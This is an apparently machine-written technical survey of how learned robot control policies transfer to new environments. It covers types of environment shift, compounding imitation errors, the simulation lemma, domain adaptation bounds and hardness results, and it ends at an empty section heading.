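# Transfer learning, multi-task learning and domain adaptation for learned control policies in new environments

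## Why a trained policy fails in a new environment

A policy is a rule that turns what a machine observes into what it does next. A robot arm's policy, for example, takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands. A learned policy is a neural network trained on data, and it often works well only under conditions close to those in the data. Transfer learning, multi-task learning and domain adaptation are three families of methods for making it work elsewhere, such as in another building, with other objects or on another robot. Researchers call the training environment the source, the environment where the policy must work the target, and any difference between the two a shift.

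Training in the new environment would avoid the problem, but data from it is usually scarce. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on reusing recorded data across environments, describes the common case, in which there is plenty of simulation data but little from the real robot, and friction, payload or body structure may change.

### The parts of a control problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states $s$ (the positions of the arm, cup and rack, and the cup's weight), actions $a$, and a distribution over starting states. The dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $R$ scores each step, say 1 when a cup lands in the rack and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

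A real robot has no direct access to the state. It gets an observation $o = \phi(s)$, such as an image, which makes the model a partially observable MDP. An image does not show how heavy a cup is, so a policy may need a memory of what happened when the arm lifted it. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, c)$, a distribution over actions given a context $c$ and the history $h_t$ of observations and actions. The context can be an instruction, a goal image or a description of the robot's body.

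There are two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected return $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Because this takes many trials, much of the training happens in simulators. Imitation learning uses an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which the network learns to give high probability to the action the expert took. Demonstrations can convey things that are hard to express as a reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

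Reinforcement learning finds actions that yield high reward under the source environment's dynamics and reward function, while behavioral cloning copies actions that suited the states the expert visited. Neither objective includes a term for any other environment, so any behavior that still works in a new environment does so because that environment resembles the source.

### A hidden context for each environment

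*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual MDP to describe a set of environments. It adds to the state a context $c$, drawn from a distribution $p(c)$, which determines the observation function, the dynamics, the reward and the starting states. For example, each value of $c$ could correspond to a kitchen with its own lamps, cups and rack. The context may change between episodes (runs of the task from start to finish) but stays constant within one, so a transition from $(s, c)$ to $(s', c')$ has probability zero whenever $c' \neq c$. The definition does not specify whether the policy can observe $c$. On a real robot it usually cannot; for example, it is not given the friction of a cup's glaze.

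Training uses a set of contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and testing another set $C_{\text{test}}$. If $J(\pi, C)$ is the policy's expected return over the contexts in $C$, the generalisation gap is

$$J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

The gap between training and test performance can be misleading on its own, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in training and test environments and so has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test performance first.

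The difficulty of the problem depends on how the training contexts relate to the test contexts. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the random seed that produces a level. Researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels for 25 million steps and test it on the full range of levels, so the training levels are a sample of the test distribution. When a policy moves from a simulator to a real kitchen, none of its training contexts are drawn from the test distribution. The policy then needs out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which means performing well under conditions that the training data did not cover.

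The contextual MDP alone gives no guarantee in either case. Kirk and colleagues consider formal guarantees almost certainly impossible without further assumptions, because one can design contexts where success in other contexts doesn't help. For example, two kitchens may look identical on camera, but one owner wants cups upright and the other wants them upside down. A policy that gets no instruction or feedback cannot satisfy both. Every transfer method therefore assumes some relation between source and target, and one can bound the lost performance only after stating that relation.

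### Four ways for a kitchen to change

In supervised learning, a new domain means a new data distribution, but *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) lists four ways environments can differ in reinforcement learning: observations, dynamics, embodiment and reward. Suppose a robot arm has learned, in one kitchen, to pick up cups and put them in a rack. Each of these differences would degrade its performance in a different way.

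**Observation shift.** Only $\phi$ changes, for example when someone bumps the camera or a lamp replaces daylight. The cup, the arm and the correct motion stay the same, but the network no longer produces that motion from the new images.

In a **dynamics shift**, the same state and action lead to a different next state, even though the task and its scoring have not changed. For example, if a robot's owner buys heavier cups with a slippery glaze, the grip that held the old cups lets the new ones slide. The first camera image may look just like the training images, so the difference may show only once the arm acts. A worn motor that delivers less force for the same command also causes a dynamics shift, although *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) models such actuation changes separately from changes in mass or friction.

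**Reward or task shift.** The arm must now load plates into the rack instead of cups. What the policy learned about reaching and about the rack may still be useful, but the old behaviour earns no reward. Plates also look different and need a different grip, so the reward is not the only thing that changes. Requiring the same cups to be placed upside down would be closer to a pure change of reward.

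**Embodiment shift** occurs when a policy trained on one robot body, with its particular joints, sensors and low-level controller, is run on another. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, point out that a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp and different points of contact for the same task of lifting a cup. A shared command format does not remove the gap, because two robots that both accept "move the hand two centimetres left" may behave differently when they physically carry it out. They distinguish this gap from changed lighting or a new procedure on the same robot.

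The contextual MDP easily represents the first three changes. It represents a new arm poorly because Kirk and colleagues assume that every context has the same action space. A policy with six outputs cannot control an arm with seven joints without a common set of actions or a mapping between the two action spaces.

In practice, several things usually change at once. Moving from a simulator to a robot, for example, usually alters both the images and the physics. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, weather and light affect the observations, the road surface affects the dynamics, and the destination affects the reward. Separating these shifts still helps when looking for a remedy, because a fix for one may not address another, just as better image processing will not stop a cup from slipping.

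### Why early errors grow

A policy's actions determine its later inputs, so one error can lead to more. An image classifier that mislabels a photograph in bad light is no more likely to mislabel the next one as a result. But suppose a robot arm trained on demonstrations closes its gripper a centimetre off centre and tilts a cup. No demonstration contained a tilted cup, so the arm's next action is worse and moves the cup even further from the positions in the training data.

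Ross and Bagnell (2010) formalized this effect in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restated it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states that the expert visits. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the policy would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps. When they do, the expected number can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the policy would average one mistake in the first case and up to 100, or one at every step, in the second. The bound is tight, since in some problems the number of mistakes does grow quadratically with $T$. In many tasks the growth is slower. If an expert could recover from any of the policy's mistakes within a few steps, each mistake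 does little damage.

DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") adds the missing states to the training data. The learned policy runs, the expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and training repeats on all the data so far. When recovery from mistakes is possible, the total cost then grows in proportion to the task length $T$. The method requires live access to both the environment and the expert.

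In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, such as joint forces, the error in execution can exceed the error on the training data by a factor exponential in the number of steps, even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly. Their proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too few to determine which system the learner faces, so a smooth, deterministic imitator that fits them well destabilises one of the two. Policies that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") or sample from a richer distribution can avoid this exponential growth in error, and so can simple cloning if the expert's data are spread widely enough.

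In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether compounding errors explain why action chunking helps cloned policies, as is usually assumed. They found that these errors mattered, but less than the fact that demonstrators act partly from memory while most policies receive only the last frame or two.

Errors can compound even without a shift in the environment, but a shift makes the first error more likely and later ones harder to undo. In a new kitchen, every image is slightly unfamiliar from the start, and if a cup is slippery, even the action the expert would have chosen in the old kitchen leads to an unfamiliar state. Reinforcement learning offers partial protection because the policy makes mistakes during training and learns to recover from them, but only under the source environment's dynamics.

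### Early tests and the origin of the problem

The idea that practice on one task can help with another dates to psychology at the start of the twentieth century, according to *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009). The survey groups methods by which parts of the Markov decision process (MDP) they allow to differ between tasks. In its running example, an underpowered car must climb a hill. A stronger motor changes the dynamics, scoring the car on its distance to the goal changes the reward, and removing the "neutral" gear changes the actions.

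Ten years later, deep reinforcement learning researchers still typically trained and tested a policy in the same simulator, which hid any loss of performance under other conditions. Zhao and colleagues measured this loss by training a simulated two-legged walker with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and then varying the conditions. Average return fell from about 3,724 without sensor noise to 2,522 at a noise scale of 0.2 and 938 at 0.4. Shifts in body mass, wind, friction and gravity reduced it less, from 3,725 without a shift to 3,229 at a scale of 0.2 and 2,462 at 0.4.

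In a comparison of seven PPO variants across five simulated robots and four kinds of disturbance, the variants with higher training return tended to be less robust in 18 of the 20 combinations. For the HalfCheetah robot under sensor noise, the correlation between training return and robustness was −0.95. Each correlation is weak evidence because it uses only seven points, but so many of them are negative that choosing a policy by its training score seems unwise.

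Varying the physics during training, the obvious fix, had mixed results. It often helped across the five robots, but on the walker it lowered the return with no shift to 3,418 and left the return at the largest shift unchanged at 2,468.

Zhao's 2020 doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning with multiple tasks and domains*, distinguishes generalising over random noise, over changed environments and over different tasks. Learning from several environments made policies more robust, but adding up their gradients (the directions in which each environment would push the network's parameters) could make learning unstable. Zhao instead computed an updated policy for each environment, then moved the shared policy as close as possible to all of them. For different tasks, Zhao factorised the network's weights so that reaching, throwing, casting and catching a ball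 in a cup could share skills. Models are now far larger, but a survey by Mehta and colleagues that covers vision-language-action models (policies built from pre-trained vision-language models) still lists out-of-distribution generalisation and transfer between robot bodies as open challenges.

### Three families of remedy

Transfer learning starts learning on the target with something carried over from the source, such as network weights, recorded experience or estimates of how valuable each action is. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and Zhou, 2020) defines the resulting policy as a function of source information $\mathcal{D}_s$ and target information $\mathcal{D}_t$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is then the special case in which $\mathcal{D}_s$ is empty.

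Multi-task learning trains one policy on many tasks, environments or robots at once, in the hope that they share structure and that the target will resemble some of them.

Domain adaptation uses knowledge of the target to correct for a known kind of difference. For example, in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) train classifiers to tell source transitions from target transitions, and lower the reward for moves that the classifiers recognize as coming from the source. If cups never slip in the simulator, the arm loses reward there for fast swings that would fail in the real kitchen.

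The families also differ in the target data that they can use. A zero-shot method uses none, and a few-shot method a small amount. The data may be a fixed set of recordings or may come from live interaction, in which the policy tries things in the target. *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for changed dynamics, covers all four pairings of fixed and live data for source and target, and keeps the target's share small. For the arm, the options look like this:

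| Family | No target recordings | Fixed recordings from the target | Live interaction with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Run the old policy unchanged | Fine-tune the old policy (continue its training) on the recordings | Continue reinforcement learning in the new kitchen |
| Multi-task | Train in many kitchens, then run the policy in a new one | Mix the new recordings into the training batches | Add trials in the new kitchen to those in the others |
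| Domain adaptation | Weigh the new cup and set the simulator to match | Make simulated images resemble the recorded ones | Estimate friction from trial grasps and correct the simulator |

Kirk and colleagues leave domain adaptation out of their survey because it uses data from the test environment. Weighing the cup is a borderline case because it provides some knowledge of that environment but no recordings from it.

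Working systems combine these families of methods. *Policy Transfer across Visual and Dynamics Domain Gaps via Iterative Grounding* (Zhang, Zhong and Lee, 2021) describes a method that alternates between making the source environment look and behave more like the target and training a policy in the corrected source. The policy then runs directly on the target. A team might also pre-train a policy on many robots, adapt the camera images and fine-tune on a few demonstrations. Such combinations make it hard to tell which step produced the result.

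### When the source does harm

Source data can make things worse. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave this a precise definition: negative transfer occurs when an algorithm does worse on the target with the source data than the same algorithm does without them. They wrote it for prediction error. In terms of return, with $A$ for the algorithm, $S$ for the source data, $D$ for the target data and $J_{\text{target}}$ for the return on the target, the negative transfer gap is

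$$J_{\text{target}}\big(A(\varnothing, D)\big) - J_{\text{target}}\big(A(S, D)\big),$$

and a positive value means harm.

Negative transfer means that a policy does worse than it would have if the same algorithm had trained only on data from the new environment. Suppose the arm racks 90% of cups in the old kitchen and 60% in the new one, after fine-tuning on some recordings made there. The 30-point drop is a generalisation gap and doesn't show whether transfer was negative. If the same algorithm reaches 40% with the new recordings alone, the old kitchen's data raised the success rate by 20 points; if it reaches 70%, that data lowered it by 10. Comparing with the best rival algorithm wouldn't isolate the effect of the old data, because the difference might come from the algorithm.

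Whether source data helps also depends on how much target data there is. With no target data, the baseline trained without the source is close to random, so almost any source looks helpful. When target data is plentiful, the baseline is strong, and even a slightly different source can make the policy worse. The same source recordings may therefore help when there are ten new demonstrations but hurt when there are a thousand. More target data can also help an algorithm identify which parts of the source to rely on.

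Transfer can fail even when the inputs are similar. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) reuses the first layer of a network across robot-arm tasks, for example from reaching to pushing, and compares each reuse with training from scratch. It cautions that inputs with the same meaning do not guarantee a benefit once the shape of the obstacles changes. Besides transfer from one source to one target, *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) discusses the problem in multi-task learning, where the natural baseline is a policy trained on the one task alone.

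Even with the right baseline, whether transfer helped can depend on the measure. Taylor and Stone list five measures of transfer, including performance before any learning on the target task (the "jumpstart"), final performance, and the time needed to reach a set level. A pre-trained policy may start well ahead of an untrained one and finish behind it. They also note that most of the methods they surveyed did not count the time spent learning the source task, which is fair if the old policy already exists but overstates the benefit of transfer if somebody has to train it first.

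## What experience in one environment can guarantee about another

The simplest assumption relating a source and a target is that their dynamics are almost the same. Theorists usually measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the next-state distributions of source and target differ by at most $\epsilon = 0.01$ for every state and action, a cup that slips 5% of the time in the source slips between 4% and 6% of the time in the target. The simulation lemma uses this one-step bound to limit how much a policy's return can differ between the two.

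### The simulation lemma

Run one policy $\pi$ in both environments, with the same rewards in each, all between 0 and $R$. The policy's value $V(s)$ is its expected discounted return from state $s$, so it is at most $R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = R/(1-\gamma)$. In each environment, the value equals the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting the target's equation from the source's cancels the rewards and leaves

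$$V_{\text{src}}(s)-V_{\text{tgt}}(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(T_{\text{src}}-T_{\text{tgt}}\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\text{src}}(s')+\sum_{s'}T_{\text{tgt}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(V_{\text{src}}-V_{\text{tgt}}\big)(s')\Big].$$

The sum with $T_{\text{src}}-T_{\text{tgt}}$ averages the same values over two different next-state distributions. At most $\epsilon$ of the probability sits in a different place, and moving it changes the average by at most the full range of the values, so this sum is at most $\epsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining sum averages the value gap one step later, which cannot exceed the largest gap over all states, $\Delta$. So $\Delta \le \gamma\epsilon R/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

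$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from how much return the robot can lose by landing in a wrong next state, and the other from the number of steps at which this can happen. If the rewards also differ by up to $\epsilon_R$ per step, the bound grows by only $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, because a reward error does not change which state the robot reaches. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 to study exploration, where an agent plans with a model estimated from limited data.

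### A 1% chance of falling

A two-state example in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows how much a small change in dynamics can reduce a policy's return. The example can be read as a walking robot that earns 1 for each step it stays upright and 0 once it is on the ground, with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the source environment the robot never falls, so the policy is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. In the target environment, the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up again. The policy's value there satisfies $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,V$, which gives about 50.3, roughly half its value in the source.

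The lemma allows a loss of 99, about twice the real one. Lobel and Parr trace the slack to the recursion, which adds another $\epsilon$ of misplaced probability at every step, even when that probability was already in the wrong place. After 200 steps at 1% each, the total would be 200%. They instead tracked how much the two state distributions still overlap after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$. For identical rewards, this gives the bound

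$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

which is 49.7 in the example, exactly what the robot loses. No smaller bound can hold for every pair of environments. The difference matters most for large shifts: at $\epsilon = 0.02$ the original lemma allows a loss of 198 to a policy that has only 100 to lose, while the newer bound gives 66.4.

Both bounds are still worst cases. If the robot gets up after ten steps on the ground in both environments, the same 1% shift leaves the policy with a value of about 91, because a fall now loses ten steps of reward instead of all the remaining reward. The bounds would be the same, since they depend only on $\epsilon$.

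Lobel and Parr show that the source's best policy, when used in the target, falls short of the target's best policy by at most twice the bound on how much a policy's value can change between the two environments. The source's best policy is at least as good in the source as the target's best policy, so its shortfall in the target can be no larger than the two policies' changes in value added together.

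Requiring every state and action to satisfy the $\epsilon$ limit is stricter than necessary. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the difference over the states and actions that the policy visits in one of the two environments. If a robot never goes behind the counter there, the friction of the floor behind the counter does not affect the average.

Total variation is a harsh measure for robots. If a deterministic simulator puts a cup at one exact point and the real cup lands very slightly away from it, the two distributions do not overlap. Then $\epsilon$ is 1, its maximum, and the bound guarantees nothing, even though the difference may be harmless.

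Recent theoretical work mostly keeps the lemma and tries to improve other things. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the tightness result as a reason to change how simulators are trained, since a sharper analysis of the gap would gain little. Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, relabel source recordings with actions that suit the target. Their guarantee contains the term $\gamma r_{\max}(\kappa+\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\kappa$ measures the relabelling error. Because $\kappa$ is added to $\epsilon$ and does not replace it, the theorem limits the harm that bad relabelling can do, but the evidence that relabelling helps comes from their experiments.

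Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, also assume that the two environments' dynamics differ by at most $\epsilon$. They study a policy with an encoder that infers the current dynamics from recent history. They split the policy's shortfall in the target into the difference between the best achievable values in the two environments, the training error in the source, and the error in adapting. Their bound is larger when small changes in the history cause large changes in the encoder's output. A smoother encoder therefore gives a better guarantee, but it can't reduce the difference between the best achievable values.

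### Imitation errors and the length of the task

A cloned policy can lose return even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, because it differs slightly from the expert's policy, which slightly changes the state transition probabilities at every step. The simulation lemma deals with a similar error, in which the policy stays fixed and a small change in the dynamics alters those probabilities.

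Ross and Bagnell proved the quadratic growth in mistakes for a task of $H$ steps with a cost between 0 and 1 per step. Write $C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ for the expert, and $\epsilon$ now for the learner's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. Then

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + H^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the learner sees the same states as a deterministic expert would, so the chance of any mistake during the task is at most $H\epsilon$. After a mistake, it may incur the maximum loss on every remaining step, at most $H$ in total. Multiplying these two bounds gives $H^2\epsilon$. The discounted version, from *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019), has the same factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ as the simulation lemma.

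The ability to recover from mistakes helps here, as it did for the walking robot. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uH\epsilon$, which grows linearly with $H$ when $u$ is a small constant. But $\epsilon$ must now be the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, which cannot be measured from demonstrations alone.

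*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no imitation algorithm avoids the quadratic growth seen in behaviour cloning, even if it can query a deterministic expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the extra cost grows only linearly with $H$ if the expert is deterministic, one network chooses the actions at every step and can represent the expert exactly, and training maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions. Under the same assumptions, if the total reward for the task has a fixed maximum, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on $H$. Quadratic growth can return if each step has a separate policy or the expert acts partly at random. In experiments on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's shortfall stayed flat or fell slightly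 as the task got longer.

Continuous actions are harder because a network that outputs joint forces never matches the expert's exactly, so an error rate that counts exact matches is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous. They also showed that if the dynamics are unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow unless the policy corrects them, no choice of network or training method can prevent this growth in the worst case when the policy learns from the expert's demonstrations alone.

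Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, respond to this result with two common practices. If the system is stable without feedback, committing to sufficiently long chunks of actions prevents the exponential growth. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller tracks the positions the policy outputs. If the system is unstable, the demonstrations have to change. Adding random noise to the expert's actions during data collection pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. On a simulated running robot, plain noise did about as well as interactive methods such as DAgger, without needing an expert on call.

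Exponential cases do occur, but the flat curve for the walker suggests they are not typical. All these results are also for a fixed environment. When a cloned policy is used in a new kitchen, the loss described by the simulation lemma can add to its imitation error.

### A change of inputs

The simulation lemma compares next states, so it does not cover a policy that sees the same kitchen through a different camera. For that case researchers borrow a result from supervised learning. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved it for classifiers, and *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation* (2020) gives it in this form:

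$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[|f-l_q|\big] \le \mathbb{E}_p\big[|f-l_p|\big] + \lVert p-q\rVert_{L^1} + \lambda^*.$$

Here $f$ is the trained predictor, $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of inputs in the source and the target, and $l_p$ and $l_q$ give the correct labels in each. The target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the input distributions, plus $\lambda^*$, the smallest combined error on both domains that any single predictor of the allowed kind can achieve:

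$$\lambda^* = \inf_{h}\Big(\mathbb{E}_p\big[|h-l_p|\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[|h-l_q|\big]\Big).$$

The proof compares $f$ with this best joint predictor, $h^*$. The target error of $f$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the disagreement between the two on target inputs. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement on source inputs by at most the distance between the two distributions. Their disagreement on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the three terms. A common variant uses a smaller distance, which counts only differences that could change how often two allowed predictors disagree.

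Estimating the source error requires source labels, while estimating the distance requires only inputs, such as unlabelled images from the new kitchen. But $\lambda^*$ also depends on $l_q$, the correct answers in the target. In the example of the two identical-looking kitchens whose owners want their cups opposite ways up, a predictor trained in the first has a source error of 0 and the distance between the images is 0, but every answer it gives in the second is wrong. Any answer that is right for one owner is wrong for the other, so $\lambda^*$ is 1, which can't be determined from unlabelled images, however many are collected.

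*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a different bound with a similar last term and concludes that one can neither control nor estimate that term without target labels. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) gives a rearrangement that replaces $\lambda^*$ with the disagreement between the two labelling functions, which also requires target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a method that gives a consistent estimate of $\lambda^*$ when some target labels are available.

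Many methods assume that the best joint error $\lambda^*$ is small. This is reasonable when only the lighting has changed and the right action stays the same, but the adaptation itself can make the assumption false. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement in which a network trained to make source and target features alike had a much higher best joint error than an ordinary pre-trained network.

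For a policy, the labels are the correct actions in the target environment. A few demonstrations there provide these labels, which hours of video without actions cannot. The bound also assumes a fixed input distribution, so it doesn't account for how errors compound over a task.

### Few training environments leave the policy uncertain

The results so far concern one source and one target. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem remains harder than ordinary supervised learning even with training in many environments from the same distribution as the test environments.

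Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows of every habitat, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning settles on using the map. If its map reading succeeds in fewer than 95% of new zoos, peeking would have been better. Peeking can therefore be the best choice for a robot that does not know how to read the next map, even though reading the map correctly works better in every zoo.

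The map contains all the information the robot needs, so formally the robot observes the full state. But it doesn't know how maps correspond to enclosures, and it can't learn this from only a few zoos. Ghosh and colleagues model this problem as an epistemic POMDP. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training experience and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability of each possible environment $\mathcal{M}$ given that experience. At the start of each episode, one $\mathcal{M}$ is drawn from this distribution and stays fixed. The full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, but the policy sees only $s$. If the prior over environments is right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time. Maximizing expected return at test time therefore means solving a partially observed problem, even though each environment is fully observed.

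They also give a task in which a policy must name the item of clothing in a picture, losing 1 point for each wrong guess and guessing until it is right. On training pictures, the best policy always gives the right label at once, so a standard algorithm learns to give one fixed answer per picture. If that answer is wrong on a new picture, the policy repeats it forever. Suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$. Always giving the more likely label has an expected return of $-0.1 \times 100 = -10$, while trying the other label after a failure has an expected return of $-0.1$. The best policy without memory of earlier guesses chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1. It guesses the more likely label 75% of the time, for an expected return of about $-0.6$.

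A good policy for new environments will therefore usually need memory, so it can learn during the episode, or at least some randomness. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the policy should be, so generic randomness is not enough. For example, a robot should explore an unfamiliar maze but act decisively in a familiar one.

To approximate this, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels, penalised each for departing from the combination of all four, and used the combination at test time. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, their method, LEEP, clearly beat PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not. The researchers acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate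 a distribution over environments, but the gain on three of the games fits the theory.

### Similar environments can still be exponentially hard

Even when one policy would do well in every environment, finding it can be infeasible. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) study environments with the same states and actions, a horizon of $H$ steps and a total reward of at most 1. They start from a version of the simulation lemma: if rewards differ between environments by at most $\xi_r$ per step and next-state distributions by at most $\xi_{tr}$, then any policy's value differs by at most $(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})H$. When both differences are much smaller than $1/H$, the problem is trivial, because a policy trained in any one environment can be used in the others.

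Guarantees of efficient transfer can fail when environments differ by about $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Malik and colleagues study environments this similar under an assumption called Weak Proximity, which also requires a single policy to be near-optimal from the starting state in all of them. They further assume that the learner can efficiently solve each environment on its own and can query the outcome of any action in any state without having to get there first. Even so, in some cases, finding a policy within 1/4 of the best linear one takes on the order of $\min\{|\mathcal{A}|^H, 2^d\}$ queries, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about $10^{15}$ queries.

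The proof uses a tree in which each action leads to a new branch, so there are $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ paths. Small differences in reward between the environments are enough to hide the one path that is good in all of them. A learner that solves any single environment finds a path that is good there but learns almost nothing about the shared path.

Learning becomes tractable again under a stronger condition called Strong Proximity, which requires one policy to be near-optimal in every environment from every state, not just from the start. The learner can then build its policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples environments, estimates the value of each action in each of them, and keeps the action with the highest average. Malik and colleagues prove that this works when the environments share deterministic dynamics. The number of environments the learner must sample is polynomial but still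 large. For 50 steps, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about two million per step.

This guarantee does not depend on the size of the reward differences. The problem is tractable because the environments agree on what to do, including after a mistake. This kind of similarity differs from the one the simulation lemma measures, and is probably closer to what an engineer means by calling two kitchens alike. The positive result covers only a toy setting, and the true boundary between tractable and intractable problems lies somewhere between the two conditions.

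### How much practice elsewhere can save

The best action may also differ between environments, as it does for the two cup owners. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider training and test environments drawn from the same distribution. They prove that in some cases, without any interaction in the test environment, every policy falls short of the best one for that environment by a fixed amount on average. In some of these cases, the shortfall is at least half of the maximum total reward.

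One option is to settle for a policy that is best on average over the distribution of environments. Ye and colleagues show that the number of training environments this requires grows much as the number of examples does in supervised learning. The other option is to let the agent practice in the target environment. They evaluate this practice by regret, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes relative to the best policy for that environment.

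Their result on pre-training seems discouraging at first. For some sets of environments, as $K$ grows, even an algorithm that knows the distribution perfectly still has at least one sixteenth of the regret of an algorithm that knows nothing about it. They suspect that the true fraction can be close to one. The knowledge from pre-training is fixed, while an algorithm that keeps practising in the target eventually learns everything it needs there.

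But for a fixed number of episodes, pre-training can reduce regret substantially. Without it, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{SAHK}$, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes. An algorithm by Ye and colleagues reduces this to roughly $\sqrt{C(\mathbb{D})K}$, where $C(\mathbb{D})$ is the number of environments needed to cover nearly all of the distribution $\mathbb{D}$. Before deployment, the algorithm collects a small set of policies such that nearly every environment has a good one, and records the return to expect from each. In the target environment, it runs the policy with the highest expected return, drops it if the actual returns do not match, and tries the next. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 50 steps and 20 possible environments, the factor in front of $\sqrt{K}$ falls from about 700 to about 4.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ye and colleagues also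 prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

When practice in the target is impossible and failure has serious consequences, Ye and colleagues recommend training in an environment close to the target rather than in a diverse set. The advice comes from a worst-case theorem, but the same action is right across real kitchens far more often than across the environments in the proof. The advice also assumes that someone knows what the target is like.

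### The quantity that each remedy reduces

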